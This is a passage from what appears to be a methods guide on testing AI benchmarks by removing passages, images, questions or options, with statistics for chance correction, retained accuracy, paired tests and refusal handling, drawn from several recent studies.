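Marking can also push a score below chance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, asked models whether claims such as "the cup is left of the bowl" were true of a photograph. Guessing would score 50%, but a Llama model from NVIDIA scored 24.2% even when given the photographs. It often replied in the wrong format, which counted as an error.

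### Choosing the chance level

When items have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of 1/*k* across items, where *k* is the number of options for each item. If half the items have two options and half have four, chance is 37.5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options gives 33.3%, which is too low. *HumanVQA* avoided the problem by cutting every item to the right option and one random wrong one, so chance was 50% on all ten of its benchmarks. Ye and colleagues set chance at zero for free-form questions and report them separately from multiple-choice ones.

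A model can beat the chance level of 1/*k* by learning which answers are common. If 60% of the answers in a yes/no benchmark are "yes", a model that always replies "yes" scores 60%. This majority-answer baseline belongs beside the chance level in any report. An ablated accuracy of 58% on that benchmark is above the 50% chance level, but it may reflect only the answer frequencies.

Shuffling the options removes most of this advantage in multiple-choice tests. Yes/no items need a different remedy, such as averaging accuracy on "yes" items with accuracy on "no" items, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Ma and colleagues balanced their items by pairing each claim with one photograph that makes it true and another that makes it false.

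### The share of accuracy retained

Write *f* for full accuracy, *a* for ablated accuracy and *c* for chance. The share of above-chance accuracy that the model retains is

$$r = \frac{a - c}{f - c}$$

On RACE, Shah and colleagues' original model scored 84.8% with the passage and 49.1% without it, so

$$r = \frac{49.1 - 25}{84.8 - 25} = \frac{24.1}{59.8} \approx 40\%$$

Dividing 49.1 by 84.8 gives 58%, because the raw ratio counts lucky guesses as retained ability.

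To see what the formula measures, suppose the model knows the answers to a share *K* of the items and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (\text{accuracy} - c)/(1 - c)$. On RACE, the model would know 80% of the items with the passage and 32% without it. Dividing the second share by the first cancels the $1-c$ and gives *r*. Real models can use partial knowledge to rule out some options, so *r* is a summary rather than a literal count of known answers.

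Ye and colleagues use the same formula. They tested the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without images:

| Benchmark | Full | Ablated | Chance | Raw ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 83 | 27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 85 | 66 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76 | 0 |
| HallusionBench, as yes/no | 59.8 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 79 | −26 |
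| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 47 | −3 |

(All figures are percentages.)

BLINK and MathVerse look equally easy to answer without images by the raw ratio, but after the correction, the model's retained share is more than twice as high on MathVerse as on BLINK. The result also depends heavily on the choice of *c*. HallusionBench has a retained share of 79% when it is scored as free-form questions with a chance level of zero. The negative shares in the table are small enough to be sampling error, but a tester should still report them unrounded, because rounding them up to zero would hide any real below-chance scoring.

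The formula doesn't give a useful result when full accuracy is close to chance. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images on multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%. Its retained share was −244%, with a 95% interval from about −1,800% to 650%. On the same questions, Gemma-3 scored below chance even with the images, so its retained share was meaningless.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues summarize their image-removal tests with a "mirage score", the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. This is the raw ratio, which is misleading for the reason above.

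The problem is worst on yes/no questions. A model that gets 70% right with images and 50% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 71%, although none of its above-chance accuracy remains. With the same guessing, a model that gets everything right with images would still have a mirage score of 50%, and one that barely benefits from images, getting 55% right with them, would have a mirage score of 91%.

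Real models show the same pattern on *HumanVQA*'s two-option items. SigLIP, a small model that matches images to text, scored 59.5% with the photographs and 49.4% with a plain grey image, a raw ratio of 83%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% and 55.2%, a ratio of 59%. But SigLIP kept none of its above-chance accuracy with the grey image, while Gemini kept 12%, so ranking them by raw ratio reverses the order.

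One of the six benchmarks behind the mirage scores, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes/no questions, while the others mostly have four or five options per question. Averaging the scores therefore combines benchmarks with different chance accuracies. Asadi and colleagues report that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy gained from adding them. This is nearly guaranteed on a yes/no benchmark, because guessing scores 50% and leaves at most 50 points to gain.

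Correcting for chance weakens their finding but doesn't overturn it, because GPT-5.1 still keeps about half of its above-chance accuracy without the images, which is a lot for a test of vision. It keeps 63% of its raw accuracy on MMMU-Pro, 67% on MedXpertQA-MM and 71% on MicroVQA. After the correction, these shares fall to 45%, 52% and 57%, taking chance as 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two, whose options run from A to E. On MMMU-Pro, the model scores 23 points above chance without the images, and the images add another 28 points.

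### Which answers survived

The model may have answered different items correctly in the two runs, so the two accuracies alone can't show whether RACE's 58% is the share of right answers that stayed right without the passage.

Let *b* be the share of items that the model got right both times. Then *f* − *b* is the share it got right only with the full input, *a* − *b* the share it got right only after the removal, and 1 − *f* − *a* + *b* the share it got wrong both times. None of these can be negative, so

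$$\max(0,\; f + a - 1) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(f,\; a)$$

*NumTrace* (2026) derives equivalent bounds for a different purpose, checking the numbers in financial analyses by AI agents.

For RACE, *b* lies between 33.9% and 49.1%, or about 1,657 to 2,400 of the 4,887 questions. Of the answers that were right with the passage, between 40% and 58% were still right without it. The upper bound on this survival rate is the raw ratio, and the lower bound matches the retained share of 40% only by coincidence. The model may have got up to 15.2% of the questions right only without the passage.

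The tester can settle this by saving the result for each item in both runs. Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, provide a worked case, although they added distracting material where an ablation would remove something. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to name an object from its plain outline, with ten options. It then had to name the same object when the outline was an opening in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene showing through. The results for 498 images were:

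| | Right in the mirror | Wrong in the mirror | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the outline | 236 | 161 | 397 |
| Wrong on the outline | 21 | 80 | 101 |
| Total | 257 | 241 | 498 |

Of the 397 answers that were right in the original run, 236 (59.4%) stayed right in the ablated run. Dividing the ablated run's 257 right answers by 397 would give 64.7%, because the 257 include 21 answers that were right only after ablation.

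McNemar's test uses the same table to check whether accuracy really changed. It ignores the items with the same result both times and compares the number lost, *L*, with the number gained, *G*. If the change to the input had no effect on accuracy, the two should be about equal:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L - G)^2}{L + G} = \frac{(161 - 21)^2}{161 + 21} \approx 107.7$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop. When *L* + *G* is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

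The test statistic can be small even when many answers change. Ye and colleagues compared two stages of one training run and found that 137 of 601 items had changed between right and wrong, although the total had risen by only three. That means 70 gains and 67 losses, which gives a test statistic of 0.07. Models that sample their answers at random also vary between identical runs, so it helps to run the full input twice and count how many items change without any ablation.

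Testers also can't use McNemar's test to decide whether a model passes the sanity check. A fall from 85% to 49% is highly significant, but 49% is still nearly twice the chance level, so they have to compare the ablated accuracy with chance separately.

### Sampling error for 400 items

The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 400 four-option items, a model guessing at random has a standard error of 2.2 points and will score between 20.8% and 29.2% in 95% of runs. For 400 yes/no items, the 95% range extends 4.9 points either side of chance, and for 400 eight-option items it extends 3.2 points.

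A score inside that range is compatible with guessing but doesn't prove it. If the model scores 27% on 400 items, its true accuracy could be as high as 31%. To claim that a model is at chance, the tester should choose a tolerance around chance in advance and show that the whole confidence interval fits inside it. Ye and colleagues used a tolerance of five points and a 90% interval to test whether a change in accuracy was practically zero. By that standard, a test with 400 four-option items would establish chance performance only if the model scored between about 23.6% and 26.4%.

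The retained share is less certain still, since it divides one uncertain number by another. With RACE's accuracies and only 400 items, the 40% would have a margin of roughly eight points either way. Ye and colleagues calculate intervals for the share with a paired bootstrap. They draw items at random with replacement, keeping both results for each item together, then recompute the share, and repeat the process 10,000 times. On MMVP, which has 300 items, the retained share of 0% has an interval from −42% to 34%, so the true share may be as high as a third.

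These formulas assume independent items, but several RACE questions share a passage, so a tester should resample whole passages in the bootstrap. Ma and colleagues similarly keep all the prompts about an image together when they resample.

### Declined answers and unusable output

Declining to answer passes the reading check, but if the tester marks those replies wrong, accuracy can fall below chance and hide how the model did on the questions it answered.

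Suppose a model declines on 240 of 400 four-option items and gets 80 of the other 160 right. It was right on half of the items it answered, twice the chance level, but its accuracy over all items is only 20%, which looks like a pass. Crediting each declined item with the 1/*k* that a guess would earn on average gives (80 + 60)/400 = 35%, or ten points above chance. The 35% is the figure to use in the retained-share formula. The 50% is also useful, but the model may have answered only the easiest items.

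Unusable output needs to be counted separately from refusals, because a model that returns an empty or garbled reply hasn't declined to answer. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory in audio language models, separates 1,595 refusals from 167 empty replies and 162 replies that stop mid-sentence. Its error analysis excludes all three groups because they contain no answer to explain.

Vadaei and colleagues count a reply in the wrong format as wrong, but treat a technical failure as missing. With *k* right answers and *u* missing ones out of *n*, accuracy must lie between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *u*)/*n*. GPT-6 Luna had one missing reply in 500 on the mirror pictures, so the bounds were 51.4% and 51.6%. They also scored the replies more leniently, accepting a letter in bold or followed by a full stop, and no total changed.

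Unusable replies have little effect on accuracy when they are rare. *HumanVQA* marked 126 of 79,680 replies (0.16%) wrong for this reason. When Ma and colleagues sent GPT-4o no image, however, 380 of its 384 replies were outside the required format, and accuracy fell by 65.6 points. When they sent a grey image, accuracy fell by only 15.6 points, to the 50% expected under their paired design for a model with no visual information. Most of the larger drop therefore came from format failures, so a tester should report the rates of declined and unusable replies for both the full run and the ablated run.

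### Separating answer priors from image use

An answer prior is a model's tendency to favour an answer because of the wording alone. A model that beats chance without the image has a useful prior, which may also account for some of its right answers when the image is present. *HumanVQA*, which studied whether models and people make mistakes on the same questions, dealt with this in two ways.

One study showed people 960 photographs with questions, either for only 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and compared each group's mistakes with those of 20 models. Models that process the image and the text separately tended to fail on the same items as people who had only glimpsed the picture. The stronger of the models that process both together made mistakes more like those of people who had taken their time. But if a model's prior determined which items it got right, these patterns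 might have little to do with vision.

Without the images, the models' accuracies fell from 57–94% to 49–60%. The researchers then rescored the answers each model had given with the image, counting only the items that model had missed without it. This left 317 to 498 items per model. On these items, all eleven of the stronger models that read image and text together still most closely matched people with unlimited time, and all six of the others still most closely matched people who had only glimpsed the picture.

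This rescoring can also help to show whether a model uses its images. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 319 items without the image, but made only about 62 mistakes on all 960 items with it. Even if all of those mistakes were among the 319, the model answered at least 80% of the 319 correctly with the image. Its prior can't explain those correct answers, because it had produced wrong answers to the same items without the image. For the weakest model, CLIP-B/16, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 18%, which doesn't establish whether it uses the images.

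The method distorts the sample on two-option items, where a guesser gets half the answers right by luck. Discarding every item the model got right without the image removes many on which it had no useful prior and leaves too many on which its prior pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on the remaining items is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on the whole benchmark. The comparison also needs the same model in both runs. *HumanVQA* had to use a newer version of Gemini Flash-Lite for the run without images because the older one was no longer available, so its result for that model is less reliable.

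The second method keeps all the items. The researchers grouped them by how hard people found them and by whether the model had been right, wrong or evenly split without the image. Within each group, they shuffled the results the model got with the image 1,000 times. This preserves the model's accuracy, the difficulty of the items and the effect of the prior, but breaks any closer link between the model's mistakes and people's. Seven of the fourteen models that read image and text together resembled the unhurried viewers more closely than 95% of the shuffles did, compared with nine when the researchers grouped the items by difficulty alone. For the other seven models, the prior, item difficulty and overall accuracy are enough to account for the resemblance.

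## Removing the question or the options

A model shown only the options should do no better than chance on the ferry item, since nothing about four days of the week suggests that Thursday is correct. The options in many benchmark items do contain clues. One option may be longer than the others or the only true statement among them, or the options together may make the missing question easy to guess.

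### The first choices-only prompts

Earlier partial-input baselines needed training on the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that general-purpose language models can beat chance from the options alone when the prompt includes a few examples. They tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on four-option items from ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text).

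Accuracy was significantly above the majority-answer baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote its wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 may have identified the right answers by their style.

To check whether the models had memorized the test, the researchers showed them each question with four copies of the right option, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well on these prompts, and accuracy rose above the baseline just once, by a small margin. But these prompts wouldn't detect a model that remembered the wording of a right answer without its letter, and remembering the wording would help in a choices-only run.

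The models might also have judged each option by itself, for example by favouring options that contain "always". To test this, the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted *m* options, including the right one, earned 1/*m* of a point. It earned nothing if it accepted only wrong options, and a quarter of a point if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so some of their accuracy came from comparing options. Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time on HellaSwag.

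The last test checked whether a model can guess the missing question. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. As a control, the researchers substituted an unrelated question from the same benchmark, which gave lower accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. They also read 50 of LLaMA-2's successes on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options could answer the invented question, and in 18 of those 43 (42%), the invented question meant the same as the original.

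Guessing the question doesn't fully explain models' accuracy when they see only the choices. The items a model got right by writing its own question overlapped only moderately with those it got right in the choices-only run. Average agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Balepur and Rudinger returned to the problem with Atrey Desai in October 2025, when models that reason at length before answering had become common. Their paper, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models from six families on 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in 285 fields. Every model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

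All twelve models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairings. With the question present, it helped in 25 pairings according to the paper's results section, or 27 according to its introduction.

The study also varied the prompt for six of the models. These are their choices-only scores on ARC:

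| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, "I don't know" offered | Reasoning, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 45.9 |

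GPT-5 Mini gained 6.5 points from reasoning. The other models gained less, except Command R, which lost a little. When the researchers raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its reasoning grew much longer but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. They infer that the models may solve these items in much the same way whether or not they write out their reasoning.

The main prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary", while the standard prompt, from the UK AI Security Institute's testing library, did not. Choices-only scores were lower under the standard prompt, mostly because models declined to answer. A choices-only score therefore depends on how strongly the prompt encourages guessing.

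The "I don't know" column is harder to interpret. GPT-5 Mini's exact score is 48.48%, which can't come from counting right answers among 1,000 items. It fits a rule that gives some replies a quarter of a point, as the 2024 study did for invalid output. If "I don't know" also earned a quarter of a point, the scores wouldn't show how often the models chose it.

Most models still scored much higher on ARC and MMLU with the question than without it. But on Super GPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same either way when they didn't use reasoning, so their ordinary scores there may come largely from the options. With reasoning, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened for all three.

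### Strategies in the reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. The researchers read 180 traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B wrote on ARC when given only the answer choices. One researcher sorted the traces by strategy, allowing more than one per trace. Another independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
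|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Looks for an option that is true by itself | Prefers "need energy to survive" because it holds for all living things |
| Eliminating | Rejects options that are false | Rejects a food chain because spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Compares properties of the options | Notices that three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses what the item asks | Decides that it must be about how to get reliable results |
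| Using a shallow cue | Relies on something unrelated to the subject | Picks 1.5 as the "messiest" number |

One trace combines several of these. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, so either could be the odd one out. It then inferred that a teacher would be more likely to ask "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees.

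On ARC, the model's guess at the question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when it chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

The low figures for failures are almost inevitable, because a model that has guessed the original question will usually answer it correctly. The 83% is more informative, but it doesn't show that the guess led to the answer. A model could choose "trees" for some other reason and then write a question to fit, and few sensible questions fit those four options.

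The researchers also tested which strategies predicted success. On ARC, relying on shallow cues was associated with failure (*p* = 0.002). They report that inconsistent traces, in which the reasoning doesn't support the chosen option, also predicted failure, but the *p*-value in their table is 0.067, above their threshold of 0.05. On MMLU, no strategy predicted the outcome. Trying to infer the question made no measurable difference on either benchmark, so it seems to help only when the guess is right.

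### How far to trust the traces

This evidence is reliable only if the traces reflect how the model made its choice, and a model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with that choice. The researchers made three checks.

They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning, and found that it kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict. They then gave the traces to GPT-5, which could tell which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. (It could not tell whether the option was right.)

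For the last check, they altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly. They duplicated the right option, added a synonym of it, put in a nonsensical option such as "banana", or turned the right option into a false statement. Every time, the model either changed its answer or mentioned the alteration in its trace.

The first two checks can't rule out that the model made up its explanation after choosing. If a hidden cue drove the choice, the model would probably choose the same option with and without reasoning, and a made-up justification would still point to that option. The altered items are better evidence, since a model that ignored its own explanation might not have mentioned the change. But a banana among three scientific purposes is easy to notice, and a model might mention it without mentioning a faint cue in the style of an option. The researchers treat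 the traces as "soft evidence".

Memorization also remains a possible explanation. ARC and MMLU had been public for years before these models appeared, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the items were in the training data. None of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, which is evidence against verbatim recall, but a model could still partly remember an item and paraphrase it. The 2024 memorization prompts don't settle this either, since they were run on four older models. A choices-only run on newly written, unpublished items would be a better test.

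### When success without the question is a flaw

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that choices-only accuracy is not enough to discredit a benchmark or a model. In most of the traces they read, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or inferred the missing question, all skills that the items were meant to test or that go beyond what they test. A model that picks out the one true statement about spiders, for example, shows some knowledge of spiders. Students with partial knowledge use the same strategies in exams.

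If a tester wants to know whether a model has some grasp of school science, success by inference is good evidence. But if the score is supposed to show how often the model could answer the question by itself, credit for reconstructing a quiz, however cleverly, inflates it. Shallow cues are a fault in either case, and the researchers propose reading the traces to find the items that contain them.

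Their example is an ARC item about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. The item breaks a standard rule of test writing, that options should be of the same kind. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

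The rewrite repaired the item but did not change the model, which still relied on picking the odd one out. A wrong answer on one item could also be luck. A convincing test would involve rewriting many items and comparing choices-only accuracy before and after.

Some cues would be hard to find by reading traces. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) asked whether right answers tend to be things people write about more. Among Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, Paris comes up far more often. For each item, they retrieved passages related to the whole set of options, without using the question, and assigned each passage to the option closest to it in meaning. They counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

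Always picking that option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing when Wikipedia was the source. The items came from a public science set and two private university exams, so this cue doesn't depend on having seen the questions. A language model trained on similar text could learn the same tendency, but the study doesn't test whether any model uses it.

Shallow cues are especially harmful when testers want a low score. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, then tested whether the model lacked that knowledge. They used WMDP-Bio, a four-option benchmark of non-hazardous questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, so a model could get nearly half the questions right without knowing any biology.

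They responded by dropping every item that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. Three independent guessers would all be right on about one item in 64, so the filter should discard few sound items by luck. But it keeps items that only one or two of the models could guess, so some cues will have survived.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. It scores the wording of each option separately, and the most probable one counts as its answer. The two versions sometimes gave different results. In one experiment, the researchers manipulated the filtered models' internal activations to make them answer 32 other questions correctly, which raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general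 tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology. They suspect a similar cause in another experiment, where training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores.

### Masking the question

A tester can also hide the question's words but keep its place in the prompt. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every token of the question with a mask. They averaged the results of three small open models (Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B) on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

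| Benchmark | Full accuracy | Question masked | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4 | 40.5 | 23 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 | 26.7 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 73.3 | 58.0 | 68 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 32.5 | 21 |

(All figures are percentages, and the retained share uses a chance level of 25%.)

The masks are strange input for these models, so some of the drop in scores may come from the masks disrupting them. They can't have disrupted the models completely, since the score on HellaSwag stayed at 58.0%, very close to what LLaMA-2 got from the options alone in 2024. Models of different sizes and generations can evidently infer a lot about the correct answer from HellaSwag's options.

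Song and Park created a new cue when they prepared the CommonsenseQA items. The original items have five options. To get four, they deleted the fifth, unless it was the right answer, in which case they deleted the fourth and moved the fifth into its place. If the right answers were spread evenly over the five positions, about 40% of them ended up in position D, which put the majority-answer baseline well above 25%. The models scored 26.7%, close to chance, so they didn't exploit this cue, but a model that had seen worked examples from the same set might have.

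### Showing an image without the question

Removing the question from a visual item leaves the image and the options. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, tried this on PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about images from Polish culture and daily life. They repeat each multiple-choice item with its options rotated, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. Random guessing on a four-option item would earn credit once in 256 tries, and the random baseline for the whole set is 0.38%.

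| Model | Full accuracy | Image and options only | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 65.9 | 56.0 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 64.1 | 51.8 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.5 | 39.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.3 | 40.0 | 88 |

The models kept between 70% and 88% of their above-chance accuracy without being given the question. Because the scoring was strict, luck explains almost none of this. The items had also been tested without their questions while they were being written. When the test models succeeded on more than about 60% of attempts, annotators revised the item, for example by writing more plausible wrong options or turning it into an open question. The scores in the table were measured after these revisions.

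Kołos and colleagues suggest that some options fit the image better than others. If a photograph shows a plate of dumplings and the options are four Polish dishes, the question is easy to guess, but choosing the right dish still requires recognizing what is in the image and knowing Polish food. As with the RACE item that asked for a title, a high score without the question doesn't prove that the model ignored the rest of the input.

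Results on the other formats show that accuracy without the question depends heavily on the options. Accuracy on yes/no items fell to between 45% and 53%, and no model answered any open question correctly.

### Withholding the options

The reverse test keeps the question and hides the options. For a model that writes text, this turns the item into an open question, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the options helped. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared the two formats on 15 benchmarks with 27 models.

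Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning. Part of this gain may be benign, because a model can work out a slightly wrong answer and then pick the nearest option. For reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the items they got right with the options and wrong without them.

Some of the gap is also lucky guessing, which Raman and colleagues subtract. Let $A_{MC}$ be the accuracy when the model reasons with the options in view, $A_{FT}$ the accuracy on the open question, and *k* the number of options. A model that solves a share $A_{FT}$ of the items and guesses the rest would score $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$. They call anything above that exploitation:

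$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 70% with four options, because guessing on the other 40% adds 10 points. If it actually scores 90%, *E* is 20 points. The maximum possible *E* is smaller for models that do well without options. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the open questions correctly, which predicts 83% with four options, so even a perfect multiple-choice score would give an *E* of only 17 points.

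The term "exploitation" is too harsh for some of what *E* includes. A model can solve an equation by substituting each option into it, which is sound mathematics, though easier than finding the solution without options. Grading may also widen the gap, because a program marked the open answers and could reject a correct one written in an unexpected form. The researchers limited this by keeping only answers that their program could mark. They also removed questions with phrases like "Which of the following", which make no sense without options.

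They defend the comparison by citing a collection of real conversations with these systems, in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A score that depends on seeing the options will therefore overstate how well the model does for most users.

They suggest a compromise in which the model reasons about the question first, then sees the options and must give a letter straight away. Under this procedure, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to performance on open questions. The procedure doesn't work for most reasoning models, which can't answer without reasoning again once they see the options. Qwen3 models are an exception, because a tester can switch their reasoning off for the second step.

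Raman and colleagues (2025) also ran choices-only tests, and found that even the weakest reasoning model did better than the best of the other models. They were comparing different models, all of which could reason in writing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger instead compared each model with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning had a small effect. The advantage of reasoning models may therefore come more from how developers train them, or from the underlying models they start with, than from the reasoning written at test time.

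### Deleting the right option

Deleting Thursday from the ferry item leaves only wrong options, and a careful reader would say so. A model that picks Saturday may be choosing the least bad option without checking whether any of them answers the question.

The result depends a good deal on how the tester lets the model decline. Song and Park replaced the right option with "No Answer" and counted that choice as correct. The three small models they tested chose it on 40.8% of ARC items, 36.5% of HellaSwag items, 32.4% of CommonsenseQA items and 17.1% of MMLU items. Guessing would give 25%, so on MMLU the models chose it less often than chance.

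In that setup, "No Answer" is always correct, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Raman and colleagues avoided this by adding the option "No other option is correct" to every item and making it the right answer only one time in *k*. DeepSeek R1 70B correctly chose it on 58% of the items whose right answer had been removed and correctly avoided it on 94% of the others. In choices-only runs with this option, reasoning models picked it 55.8% of the time, more than twice as often as they should have. Their traces suggest that they treated the missing question as a trick.

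A model may also pick a wrong option because it never knew the answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore looked separately at items that a model had answered correctly in all three runs. They used 1,118 ten-option mathematics items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and deleted the correct option from each. The prompt offered four points for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. In the main version, it also told the model to decline if no listed option was valid.

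| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Wrong choices after deletion, warned | Wrong choices after deletion, told only the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 10.2 | not run |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 12.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 19.4 | not run |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 27.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 45.5 | 75.7 |

(The last two columns cover only the items that the model had solved in all three runs.)

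These models had found the right answer three times, but when it was removed, they still picked a wrong one, even after an explicit warning. GPT-5-mini did this 42.2% of the time on 340 MMLU items from a range of subjects.

The results without the warning are weaker evidence against the models than they look. A right answer earns four points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 20% sure of an option. A model that assumes the right answer is listed, as it is in nearly every test, has good reason to guess. If the reward stays the same, changing the penalty to half a point or two points moves this threshold to 11% or 33%. The models' behaviour hardly changed with the penalty, so they don't seem to have been choosing by expected score.

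Explicitly giving models the option to decline a question helps, but it has a drawback. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) merged the options of several questions about one passage into a single list and had models match each question to an answer. It then deleted two of every five right answers from the list, and the instructions allowed "none" for any question. Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an answer from the list for between 87% and 100% of the questions whose right answer had been deleted. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for only 17%.

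When the same questions appeared as ordinary multiple-choice items with "none of these" as an option, every model's rate of wrong answers fell, to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models tested also declined more often when the right answer was there. Gemini 3.6 Flash's wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 27.8% to 12.0%, while its needless refusals rose from 14.4% to 27.0%. A tester who deletes right options should leave them in place on some items and report both rates, because otherwise a model that declines everything would get a perfect score.

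## Removing the passage or the image

The reading check removes the passage, document or image and keeps the question. Some researchers would let the model answer from what it already knows, some expect it to do no better than guessing, and some want it to decline to answer.

### Answer, guess or decline

The exam question about the vibrating rubber band best illustrates the case for letting a model use prior knowledge. A pupil who asks it wants the answer, "sound", and doesn't care whether the model found it in a retrieved sentence. On this view, a right answer without the context counts against the model only if the model couldn't have reached it from prior knowledge.

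A model that has to choose an option without the context should score at chance under the stricter definition that Shah and colleagues prefer. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to images in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, writing that once the image is removed, "a model that was reading the image should now fail".

Asadi and colleagues want the model to decline and ask for the missing image, because an image can fail to upload or get lost between two steps of an automated system. A model that answers anyway, even correctly, fails by this standard because it gives the user no sign that anything went wrong.

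Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions without their passages. It declines to answer 40, gets 36 right and gets 24 wrong. If the model should decline whenever the passage is missing, all 60 answers are failures. If it should guess, the 40 refusals can be counted as 10 correct guesses, which brings its accuracy to 46%, and the 21 points above chance need explaining. If it can use prior knowledge, the 24 wrong answers are failures, but the 36 right ones may be acceptable.

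Much of the disagreement over how a model should respond to a missing passage or image can be resolved by looking at the question. If the question refers to the context ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), medical knowledge can't supply the answer, and declining is the only sensible reply. If it doesn't, the model can help the user honestly by saying that the document is missing and then answering from memory.

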